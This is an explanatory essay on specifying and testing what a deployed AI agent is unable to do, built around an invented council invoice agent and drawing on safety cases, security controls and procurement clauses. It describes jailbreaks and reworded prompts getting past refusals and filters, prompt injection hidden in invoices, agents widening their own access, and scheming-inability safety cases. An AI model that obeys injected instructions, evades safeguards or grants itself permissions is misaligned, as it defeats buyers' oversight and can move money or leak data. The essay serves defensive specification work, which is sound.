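# Specifying and verifying what a deployed AI system is unable to do

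## What "unable" can mean for an AI system

A negative capability specification is a written requirement that an AI system be unable to bring about a named effect, such as releasing a payment or reaching the internet, under stated conditions. An inability claim is a supplier's assertion, with evidence, that its system meets such a requirement. Buyers want these claims because many AI systems now operate other software as well as answer questions, and because a general-purpose system has far more skills than any one buyer needs.

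Someone who says "I can't drive you home" may never have learned to drive, may have no car, or may have had three glasses of wine. Each of these reasons can stop being true in a different way. When a supplier says a system "cannot" do something, the word has the same range of meanings, and the meaning determines what evidence a buyer should ask for and how long that evidence stays valid.

### Models, agents and the software around them

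A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or change what it does by training it further.

A model only produces text. To let it act, developers surround it with a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that names an operation and its details, such as looking up purchase order 4417. The harness runs the operation or refuses it, then returns the result to the model as new input. To pay a bill, for example, the model writes a request to pay and other software moves the money. An agent is a model working in this loop towards a goal, often over many steps. *Emerging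 Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), acknowledges that the term has no settled definition and offers a working one, a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user.

A buyer gets a whole system, whose abilities can differ from those of the model inside it. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, give the example of a model that has no skill in cyber attack. If the deployer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) include the documentation for a piece of attack software, the system may show a skill that the model alone lacked. A claim that a model is unable to do something therefore does not automatically apply to a product built on it.

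### Capability, affordance and disposition

The same framework, written at the London research organisation Apollo Research, supplies most of the vocabulary for pulling "cannot" apart.

A supplier may mean that the model lacks the skill. Capability, in this sense, is what a model can do when someone tries hard enough to make it, whether or not it normally does so. Sharkey and colleagues define "absolute capabilities" as everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of resources. If true, a claim that a skill is missing is the most durable kind, since nobody can misuse a skill that does not exist. It becomes false when someone trains the model further on suitable examples, finds a better way of prompting it, gives it reference material, or swaps in a newer version that has the skill. A tool can also fill the gap. The framework's example is a model such as GPT-4, which may fail to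 add two six-digit numbers but can do the sum once it can browse to an online calculator.

Or the supplier may mean that the system lacks an affordance, which is a means of acting that the deployment gives the model, such as a tool, a credential or a network connection. A model able to browse the web cannot do so in a system with no internet connection. At the extreme, a model in cold storage, which nobody has loaded onto a computer, cannot even hold a conversation. Such claims hold however capable the model is, as long as the barrier is sound. They become false when an administrator adds a tool or widens a credential, or when somebody finds a hole in the barrier. The agent can also make them false by using one affordance to gain another. For example, an agent with a web browser but no email account may be able to open an account. Sharkey and colleagues call everything a system could do,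 including with affordances it could acquire, its "reachable" capabilities. A buyer who checks only what the agent can do now will miss some of these. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend, as their main policy proposal, that any proposed change to a system's affordances be audited.

In the remaining case, the system has both the skill and the means, but something stops it from using them. Often this is a disposition, which is what a model tends to do or refuse when it could do otherwise. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users who "jailbroke" it, with prompts crafted to get round the refusals, obtained that content. The obstacle may also be a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. Rewording a prompt can get past either obstacle. Further training can also erode the tendency to refuse, and an operator can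 switch off a classifier.

Where classifiers belong is debatable. Sharkey and colleagues count guardrails and prompt filtering among the limits on affordances, which makes sense because a filter, like a missing tool, restricts the system from outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum instead separates deterministic controls, such as network rules and sandboxes (isolated computing environments), from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers. The second distinction matters more to a buyer. A payment system that works properly rejects every release order from an account without release rights, however the order is worded, whereas a classifier estimates whether a request is bad and will sometimes be wrong.

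Careful writers still conflate these senses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is a guide to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It sensibly distinguishes limits that come from design or configuration from limits intrinsic to the model. But its example of an intrinsic limit combines the claim that the system is not capable of serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, with the claim that training makes it refuse disallowed requests across the tested scenarios. Refusals in tested scenarios are evidence about the system's disposition, but they don't support a claim about what it could do after modification.

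*Safety Cases* (2024) requires an inability argument to show that a system would be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly requires that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Both definitions concern only the system's capability, which is much narrower than what most buyers mean by "unable". A buyer usually cares whether the effect can happen in its own deployment. A missing credential may prevent that very effectively, but this protection depends on the deployment staying as it is.

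European regulation treats these senses of "unable" as separate sources of risk. Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. *Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph in the EU AI Act, lists model capabilities, access to tools and "the potential to remove guardrails" as separate factors.

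### An invented example: the council's invoice agent

Suppose that a city council wants to buy an agent for its accounts office. The council is invented, and so is the product. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers send in, matches each one to a purchase order, and drafts a payment. A clerk looks at the draft and releases the money. The council writes down three requirements:

- **R1.** The agent is unable to release a payment or change a supplier's bank details.
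- **R2.** The agent is unable to send data outside the council's network.
- **R3.** The agent is unable to give substantive help in writing attack code.

R1 is about authority. The council meets it by giving the agent an account in the payment system that can create drafts and do nothing else. This makes R1 a claim about affordances, which someone can check by reading the account's permissions. Looking for a less capable model would be the wrong way to meet R1, because any model that can draft a payment could work out how to release one. The restriction's value still depends on the clerk reviewing the drafts. If the clerk approves two hundred a day without opening them, the agent in practice decides who gets paid, although R1 remains technically true. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval steps which people click through passively may create only an illusion of oversight.

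R2 also concerns means, but here the agent needs access to the data that the requirement protects, because it cannot match invoices without reading them, bank details included. The council therefore has to withhold any way to send that data out. The same issue brief explains why this matters, using what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The council's agent needs the first two to do its job, since strangers write the invoices, so the council can remove only external communication. However, if the model runs on the supplier's servers, every invoice leaves the council's network as soon as the agent reads it, and R2 as worded is false from the first day.

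R3 depends little on means, because attack code is text, which a model can produce without a tool or credential. The council could have the harness accept only drafts with fixed fields for supplier, amount and order number, which would leave little room for a program, but a single free-text box for "notes to the clerk" would provide that room again. The model probably has the skill too. A general-purpose model good enough to reconcile invoices can almost certainly write code, and much of what makes someone good at programming also helps with writing attacks. A supplier that offers to meet R3 is therefore usually offering refusals and filters, even if it describes the system as "unable" to write attack code. The alternative is a real capability claim, based on a model that never learned the skill or one from which developers have tried to remove it by unlearning.

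### Least privilege and least functionality

Computer security dealt with negative requirements long before AI agents were sold. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. The most widely adopted is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes suspected misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege and need an audit.

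The paper's principle of separation of privilege also fits the council closely. A lock with two keys, held by different people or programs, is safer than a lock with one, and the agent's draft and the clerk's release are two such keys. The paper's glossary defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the information, which nearly matches the wording of R2. Saltzer and Schroeder also ask whether a user named O'Hara could access file X in any way. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. R1 needs the same checks, because an agent that has no release rights but can edit account permissions can grant itself those rights and then make a release.

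(Readers who come from security should watch one word. In the 1975 glossary a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to use some object. In the vocabulary of AI evaluation, that ticket is an affordance.)

Least privilege is now a standard control. It is listed as AC-6 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. The text of AC-6 appears in FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the rules for cloud services that US federal agencies use. AC-6 allows only the accesses needed for assigned tasks, and it covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent fairly well. The relevant control for R2 is AC-4, on information flow, which governs where information can travel. NIST separates this from access, which concerns who may see the information.

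A companion control, CM-7, is called least functionality and limits what the system offers, while AC-6 limits what a user or process may reach. Under FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, an organisation configures a system to provide only the "mission-essential capabilities" it has named, and prohibits or restricts unwanted functions, ports, protocols and software. For software, the catalogue lets an organisation either allow everything except what is on a list or refuse everything except what is on a list. FedRAMP includes the refuse-by-default version in its two upper baselines and the allow-by-default version in none. Saltzer and Schroeder had already given the reason for refusing by default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to let something through, which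 may go unnoticed in normal use.

According to NIST's commentary on CM-7, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, some functions a system provides by default may be unnecessary for the organisation's work. A general-purpose model is an extreme case, since the council wants invoice matching but also gets poetry, chemistry and programming. Unneeded functions are harder to remove from a model, because an administrator can close a network port by changing a setting, but no setting in a model's weights corresponds to attack code. The old controls apply to R1 and R2 with little difficulty, but for R3 they describe the goal without specifying how to achieve it.

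NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI in a project that has been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026. The project's proposed use cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems, but the outline NIST released for discussion in January 2026 covered predictive AI instead.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Let *x* stand for one complete attempt to bring about the forbidden effect: a prompt, a set of files, a sequence of steps, any further training that the specification allows for. Let *S(x)* mean that the attempt succeeds. Then

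- the system is able if there is at least one *x* for which *S(x)* is true;
- the system is unable if *S(x)* is false for every *x*.

A single real success, such as a working exploit, shows that the system has the ability, though a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence. A failure rules out only one value of *x*. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible strings of a hundred words, so a million prompts cover a tiny fraction of them, and no finite number of failures can prove inability unless the tester can try every possible input. A run of clean tests can limit how often the effect is likely to occur on inputs like the tested ones, but an attacker can choose different inputs.

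Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same difficulty in their own field. They called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", because proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Ordinary use does not help prove it, because ordinary users do not try the improper routes. They proposed inspecting the mechanism line by line and keeping it small enough to make that feasible. A claim about affordances can escape the asymmetry in the same way. If every route to a payment passes through a check on the account's permissions, and the agent's account has no release permission, the agent cannot release a payment whichever of the 10<sup>400</sup> prompts someone sends.

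It covers them only if the description of the system is right. By 1975 testers had tried to break into many general-purpose computer systems, and every exercise showed that users could write programs that obtained unauthorised access. The two authors also warned that mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them.

No comparable inspection exists for a missing skill, because nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that the skill is absent. *Safety Cases* relies on assumptions instead. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists the strategies that users or the AI itself might pursue if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The system must fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned (trained further) on them, using a method that reliably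 brings out any ability it has. It must also keep failing them after any learning or modification during use. Finally, the red team must be about as good at thinking up strategies as the users and the AI are. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the last becomes harder to accept as models improve.

For refusals and filters, neither inspection nor this kind of testing can establish that a system is unable to do something. Security offers a more modest substitute, the work factor, which compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26<sup>4</sup>, or 456,976, possibilities. That is a fair obstacle to someone typing at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can go through them all in less than half a second. The calculation is easy because it considers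 only one attack, trying every combination. They add that when an attacker searches for a flaw instead, it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long the search will take. Looking for phrasing that slips past a filter is a search for a flaw. A supplier answering R3 with a filter can truthfully report how skilled its testers were and how much effort they spent without success, but it cannot conclude from this that no such phrasing exists.

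## Writing a prohibition that can be tested

A requirement is testable once the supplier and the tester can agree in advance on what would count as a failure. The council's three requirements cover the right risks, but the two sides could still disagree about whether the product had met them. "The agent" could include or exclude the supplier's servers, and R3 sets no time limit, so the attacker could have a weekend or a year.

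### The parts of a usable requirement

Even careful suppliers can leave the scope of a claim undefined. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and admired its clarity, but could not establish exactly what it covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment to one research group or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

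A negative capability specification avoids most of these disputes if it states:

1. the exact system and version;
2. the forbidden effect;
3. who might try to cause it, and with what skill, time and money;
4. the operating conditions;
5. the tolerated failure rate, and how confident the tester must be in it;
6. the evidence the supplier owes;
7. the changes that void the claim;
8. the remedy if the claim turns out to be false.

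A product name is not enough to identify the version. Many suppliers build on a model that another company runs, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that such a model can change without notice. The buyer should therefore record the model's identifier, the harness version, the system prompt and the list of tools.

Operating conditions need the closest reading because a supplier can use them to weaken a promise. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a definition from systems engineering. Let *A* be the set of behaviours that a contract assumes of the surroundings and *G* the set that it guarantees. A component satisfies the contract if all its behaviour falls within *G* ∪ *Ā*, where *Ā* is everything outside *A*. This means that the component either keeps the guarantee or acts in a situation where the assumptions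 have already failed. If the council's supplier assumes that "no invoice contains hostile instructions", an agent that reads an invoice containing them and pays a fraudster has not broken the contract. The buyer therefore needs a contract whose assumptions do not rule out the events it fears most.

*Structured Approach* reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases do not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. The specification should settle this, as well as how to treat missing evidence. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for writing specifications for business agents, Song (2026) distinguishes a lookup that succeeded and found nothing from a lookup that failed. A payment log with no unauthorised releases supports R1 only if the logging was working. Song also counts an inconclusive result on a safety rule as a failure, which gives the supplier a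 reason to make its tests conclusive.

A claim also needs an end date. *Safety Cases* ties each safety case to a "deployment window", after which someone must reassess it. Barrett and colleagues found no such limit in DeepMind's case. They add that DeepMind relied on the absence of some abilities that also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. Outside changes can also alter an agent's behaviour while its own code stays the same. Song lists a provider retiring a model version, a policy owner revising a rule and another department altering a data format.

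*Procuring Trust*, a law firm article by Markham (2026), recommends matching liability to practical control, so that a supplier is liable for updates it makes and a customer for data it supplies. Compensation may come too late, so the buyer also needs its own way to stop the system. A supplier may be slow to switch off a product that earns it money.

### R1: from a rule to a barrier

In the invented example, R1 began as a line in a manager's email: "The assistant must not make payments."

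A supplier could comply by pasting that sentence into the system prompt. The agent would then probably tend to follow the instruction, but it would still be able to pay. Formal contracts can mislead in the same way. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what agents do and spend, gives the example of a data-analysis agent that cannot call payment interfaces "even if technically accessible". If the interface is accessible, "cannot" is true only to the extent that other software enforces the contract.

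A use restriction can be mistaken for an inability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, enforces its *Usage Policy* in two ways. It may warn or suspend a customer it suspects of a violation, usually after the event, and it runs safeguards that block some outputs as they occur. Only the blocking could support a claim that a user is unable to get something. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, advises developers to rewrite use restrictions as requirements for safeguards. "Users are not allowed to" carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" do so.

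The council therefore first revises the prohibition to "The agent is unable to make payments." An instruction in the system prompt is no longer enough to comply. "Make" is still vague, because drafting a payment is part of making one and drafting is the agent's job.

An engineer might then propose "The agent has no access to the release-payment tool." Anyone can check this against a list of the agent's tools, and the supplier knows exactly what to build, but money can still move without that tool. An agent that can edit supplier records could change the account that receives payment for an invoice a clerk has already approved. If the payment system lets users create rules, the agent could add one that releases every draft payment under £50. An agent with a web browser might log in to the bank.

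Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the general argument for prohibiting effects rather than actions. Someone who writes rules about which actions an agent may take has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. It is easy to say that a self-driving car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or steering would lead to a crash. In their system, the parties state what must stay true, and the agent must prove mathematically before each action that the action will keep it true. With a total budget of €2,000, for example, the agent can make payments of any size in any order, as long as it proves that each one, including fees, keeps the total within the budget.

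Naming effects also has drawbacks. In the system Ciliberto and colleagues describe, somebody must write an accurate description of what each tool does to the world, and the guarantee is only as good as that description. They also concede that enforcement cannot correct a contract that states the wrong thing. A buyer without a proof checker can read a list of tools in ten minutes, but to check an effect it must work out every way the tools could cause it.

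The sensible compromise is to state the effect in the requirement and list the tools in an annex, as the supplier's account of how it meets the requirement. In Song's method, the specification contains numbered rules about behaviour, while tool names, access settings and test scripts are in other documents that cite those numbers. The specification never cites those documents, so an engineer can rename a tool without reopening the contract. Nobody reuses a rule number, so old test results still refer to the right rule. Song illustrates the method with constructed cases and no controlled experiment, so this is design advice, though it takes little effort to follow.

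The council's next wording is "Nothing the agent does causes money to leave a council account, or changes where money will go, without separate approval by a member of staff." This covers the altered bank details, the automatic rule and the browser, including versions of them the council has not thought of.

The tolerated failure rate remains. R1 can be absolute because the payment system checks permissions the same way every time, so a single unauthorised release shows that something is broken. With a percentage the supplier could explain that release away as within tolerance. Song, too, sets the target for safety rules at 100 per cent of repeated trials and the target for ordinary quality at 95 per cent. The finished requirement reads:

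> **R1.** *System:* invoice agent version 3.2, with the model, harness, system prompt and tools recorded in Annex A, using its own account in the payment system. *Effect:* nothing the agent does causes money to leave a council account, or changes the account that money will go to, unless a named member of staff separately approves that payment or change. *Who and when:* this holds whatever an invoice contains or a clerk types, including text written to mislead the agent, but does not cover administrators of the payment system. *Tolerance:* zero failures. *Evidence:* before launch and every quarter, an export of the account's permissions, the log of refused releases, and the results of an independent tester's attempts on every route in Annex B. *Void:* after any change to the model, the tools, the account's permissions or the approval rules, until the tester repeats the checks. *Remedy:* the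 council may disable the account at once, and the supplier bears any loss arising from a part it controls.

If the agent misled a clerk into approving a false invoice, that would not breach R1. The council should cover that case with a separate requirement on the accuracy of drafts, which the supplier can meet only for some percentage of them. Adding that requirement to R1 would turn R1 from an absolute requirement into a statistical one.

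### R2: whose system, and which destinations

R2 originally read "The agent is unable to send data outside the council's network", which is false from the first day if the model runs on the supplier's servers. To fix it, the council must decide what the sentence is about.

A requirement on the model would achieve nothing here, because the harness does all the sending and the supplier could truthfully state that the model has no network connection. A requirement on the model makes more sense when the prohibition concerns a skill, since the developer's tests are a starting point for every product built on that model. The buyer still needs tests of the finished product, because *Safety Cases* notes that better software around a model has substantially raised what models can achieve. A requirement on the product suits the supplier, which controls the product and can test it for all its customers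 together, but it leaves out the council's firewall and the email connector that a council administrator switches on in March. A requirement on the whole deployment matches what the council cares about, but no single party controls all of it. The council can choose this option and still be fair to the supplier if it assigns each condition to whoever controls it.

The council must also choose between listing what it forbids and listing what it allows. A list such as "no email, no file-sharing sites, no web uploads" is quick to write and stops the obvious routes, but it doesn't stop a route that nobody listed. The council can instead name the permitted destinations and refuse the rest. Ciliberto and colleagues use this form in an example where a travel agent's software handles a family's passport. Their clause, *disclosed* ⊆ *approved*, means that every party that has received the passport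 must be in an approved set, whose only member is the consulate. Their enforcement software doesn't have to recognise that an email is fraudulent to reject its request to send the passport elsewhere.

Allowlists need upkeep, since every legitimate new destination requires a change to the contract. They can also be too coarse. The council has to allow the payment system, and each payment carries a short reference that appears on the recipient's bank statement. An agent acting on instructions hidden in an invoice could write another supplier's account number in that reference, and the clerk would send it out by releasing the payment. The list therefore has to name each destination and the data that may go there.

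> **R2.** *System:* as in R1, plus the supplier's servers and the council's network. *Effect:* data that the agent reads or produces goes only to the destinations in Annex C, and each receives only the fields listed for it. The supplier's model service receives invoices and purchase orders and keeps neither after replying. The payment system receives drafts, with the payment reference limited to the invoice number. *Who and when:* as in R1. *Tolerance:* zero transfers to unlisted destinations and zero unlisted fields. *Evidence:* the council provides its firewall rules, the supplier provides its retention settings and a list of its subcontractors, and an independent tester tries to send marked dummy data out through every connection. *Void if:* either party adds a tool, connection or subcontractor. *Remedy:* the council may cut the connection immediately, and each party is responsible for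 the settings it controls.

The first revision replaces the list of banned channels with a list of allowed destinations, which rules out channels that nobody foresaw. The second names the fields, which rules out misuse of an allowed channel. Including the supplier's servers prevents the supplier from meeting R2 by defining those servers as outside the system.

### R3: a forbidden skill tangled with wanted ones

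R3 states that the agent is "unable to give substantive help in writing attack code". The phrase "attack code" is harder to define than "payment", because defenders do much of the same work as attackers. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw starts by looking for it, as an attacker does, and often writes a small exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to prove that it is real.

According to the trade site IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cyber activity into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and blocks the first two on its model Fable 5. Ransomware is prohibited, while exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) count as high-risk dual use. Anthropic says that high-risk dual-use work is part of security professionals' day-to-day jobs, and that context separates legitimate uses from harmful ones. It also acknowledges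 that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited group. A tester given only the text of an answer therefore could not always tell whether it broke R3.

How much this matters depends on what the buyer wants from the system. Take a software company, also invented, that buys an agent to review its code. If it forbids "help in finding or exploiting vulnerabilities", it forbids the work it bought the agent to do. If it forbids only exploits, the agent can report flaws but may be unable to show which of them are serious. The company would do better to let the agent write exploits and require that it be unable to run them against any machine outside a test network. The claim to check is then about the agent's affordances rather than its skill, which makes it easier to check. The council doesn't need to distinguish finding flaws from exploiting them, because invoice matching requires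 neither, so it can forbid program code of every kind.

A testable prohibition also has to define the attacker. The most detailed published scale of attackers is in Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), *Safety case template for frontier AI*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Their "technical non-expert" might be a data analyst with no security background, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. At the top of the scale, a well-resourced state spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation lasting years. Goemans and colleagues use "uplift" to mean that an AI system lets an attacker work as effectively as someone on a higher step of the scale. The prohibition needs a definition like this because "substantive help" could otherwise include explaining what a password is.

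A nervous buyer may want a prohibition that covers everyone, such as "The agent is unable to help any person carry out any cyber attack." No supplier could show that this is true. Goemans and colleagues distinguish conventional attacks, which testers can list and try, from novel ones, which by definition testers cannot list in advance. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the system offline. The Open Contracting Partnership warns in *Contract clauses*, its guidance for public buyers of AI, that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. A worse danger is that a less scrupulous supplier may agree to a prohibition it cannot show it meets.

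The permitted failure rate should also be limited to what testers can measure. *Safety Cases* suggests 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe during the deployment window, and recommends lower limits for worse outcomes. Goemans and colleagues do not quantify the overall risk, because nobody can yet measure it reliably, and use numerical thresholds only for scores on particular tests. The second approach is safer for a buyer. A tester can check a limit such as "at most 1 success in 100 attempts from an agreed set, with 95 per cent confidence", and about 300 independent attempts without a success would establish it. The limit should apply to each kind of attempt separately, because an average can hide a failure. Song describes a software release that raises overall accuracy from 86 to 91 per cent while introducing a 4 per cent failure rate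 on a rule against, say, leaking personal data.

The supplier's own settings are easy to overlook. Anthropic runs a programme that lets approved security teams use its models with adjusted safeguards, and one tier permits exploit development. The same model can therefore comply with or refuse the same request depending on which account the supplier uses, so R3 has to specify the account the claim covers.

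> **R3.** *System:* as in R1, with the model provider's standard cyber safeguards switched on and no exemption from them. *Effect (a):* the agent's output consists only of a supplier number, an amount, an order number and one of twenty fixed reason codes, and the harness rejects anything else. *Effect (b), if the council switches on free-text notes:* the agent does not supply program code that runs, or step-by-step instructions for breaking into a computer. *Who and when:* anyone who can use the clerk's screen or send an invoice, has some technical knowledge but no security training, and can spend £1,000 and three weeks. *Tolerance:* no failures are allowed for (a). For (b), tests must show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 attempt in 100 succeeds for each agreed kind of request, and two testers who fit the description must have no success in three weeks of unscripted attempts. *Evidence:*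 the harness's output rules, full transcripts of all attempts, and a statement of who the testers were. *Void if:* the supplier changes the model, the safeguards or the account. *Remedy:* the council switches off free-text notes, and the supplier has ten working days to correct the fault before the council may end the contract.

Part (a) avoids the question of which code counts as attack code by leaving almost no room for any. It also removes the free-text box, which clerks would probably miss. Part (b) keeps the box but makes a weaker promise, which covers only one kind of attacker and takes hundreds of attempts to support.

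### Templates for arguing that a skill is missing

R1, R2 and part (a) of R3 depend on barriers around the model. *Safety Cases* calls the reasoning behind such claims a control argument, and distinguishes it from inability and trustworthiness arguments by comparing an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. A control argument is like saying that the robber is in jail, an inability argument that the robber is an infant, and a trustworthiness argument that the robber does not steal. A supplier that wants to meet R3 by showing that its model lacks the skill is making an inability argument, and the template by Goemans and colleagues sets out what the supplier would have to demonstrate.

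They use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, which breaks each broad claim into narrower ones until a document or a test result can support the narrowest. They also attach "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. In outline, their chain of claims for cyber attack runs as follows.

| Claim | Argument that leads to the next claim | Evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
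| Deploying the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate known kinds of attack from novel ones, then take the easiest known ways of doing harm | Expert review of the list; monitoring and an emergency plan for novel attacks | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Replace the real attack with safer proxy tasks | Expert opinion; trials of how people at each level score | Evaluators may prefer tasks that the system does badly |
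| The system stays below a set score on one test of finding flaws and another of exploiting them | Choose how to run the tests: automatically, with a human helper, or as a trial with human attackers | Test results; independent review | Scores on separate tasks may miss what the system can do by combining skills |
| The tests did not underestimate the system | None: the chain ends here | Report on how testers drew out its best performance; results after fine-tuning | A state may have better training data than the testers |

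Most of the tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade. The weakest step in the argument is the substitution in the second row, from failing an exercise to being no help in a real attack.

DeepMind's case contained the same kind of step, and Barrett and colleagues criticized it. They found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the ability in deployment. They also disputed the premise that a model would need the stealth of a top human to do severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without stealth; privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks were enough. A buyer who receives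 such an argument should check whether the proxy tasks represent the real harm and whether the harm could happen without the missing skill.

Suppliers can make the substitution less fragile by reporting a margin of safety, as *Safety Cases* recommends. They report how the system does on easier versions of the hardest task and on its component steps, not just that it failed the task. A model that fails even the easier versions and the individual steps is further from danger than one that completes nine steps out of ten and might complete the tenth with a better harness or prompt.

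Inability arguments are becoming weaker for the strongest general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* already rated capability tests as strong evidence for weak systems and poor evidence for very capable ones. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects future systems to become too capable for inability arguments to work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which revises DeepMind's safety case, sees strong grounds for removing the inability branch and relying on controls. In cyber security, a developer that lets approved customers use its model to develop exploits can hardly argue that the model lacks the skill.

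Google DeepMind planned for this change in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes an inability case for models without a dangerous skill and a control case for models that have it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through a control case. It argues that a model with its safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a threshold, and that the developer can notice and correct a weakening safeguard before the risk crosses that threshold. The paper allows one month for the correction but calls that figure an arbitrary placeholder. A council that switches on free-text notes should replace it with the time its own supplier needs to repair a filter, and keep the notes off while the filter is being repaired.

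## What contracts and procurement rules now say

A contract can address an unwanted effect by requiring that the system be unable to cause it, by forbidding someone from using the system that way, or by requiring the supplier to report changes that make it more likely. The choice matters most after something goes wrong, because it determines whether the supplier is at fault. Suppose the invented council's agent releases a payment. If the supplier promised that the agent could not release payments, it has broken its contract, but if the terms only forbade clerks from using the agent to pay, it has not. If the supplier had to report changes, it is at fault only if it knew of a relevant change and did not report it.

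Recent government contracts rely heavily on prohibitions and notice requirements. They also give buyers some useful rights to test a system and switch it off, but seldom state what the system must be unable to do.

### The US General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which US federal agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it released a draft clause, 552.239-7001, for its AI contracts. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

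This is close to the opposite of a negative capability specification, since it required the system to comply with requests. However, the supplier did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. On a natural reading, the supplier could keep a refusal that came from training but would have to switch off a separate filter that enforced its own policy. Two products could therefore have refused the same request, and only the one whose refusal came from training would have complied with the rule.

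The draft would have complicated a requirement like R3, on attack code. The council's version of R3 depends on the model provider's standard cyber safeguards, which the provider applies under its own policy. An agency that wanted those safeguards would have had to ask for them, which it could have done because the draft let the parties revise the licence paragraph for a particular order.

Other paragraphs came closer to requiring an inability. The draft barred the supplier from sending government data outside agreed premises or services, or allowing anyone else to, without written consent. This resembles R2, because a supplier could break the rule by leaving a route open. The draft also called for access controls and "policy enforcement points" to keep each customer's data separate. It did not list permitted destinations or require anyone to try to get data out, so a buyer would have had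 little evidence that the supplier was complying. It also called for controls that could "prevent, and reject" the entry of personal information into the system, but only to the extent that the supplier already had such tools.

The supplier also had to give the government a way to oversee the system and intervene. An agent that releases payments by itself could satisfy this requirement if an official had a button to stop it. R1 is stricter because the agent cannot move money until a member of staff approves the payment.

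Suppliers objected to much of the draft, and GSA published a heavily revised version on 17 June. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that the revision removed both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The government could now use the system only for the purposes in the contract or order, and only through the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new text also said suppliers need not disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets. This protection is reasonable, but it means that buyers who want to check a claim that a system lacks a skill have to do so from outside, unless they negotiate more access.

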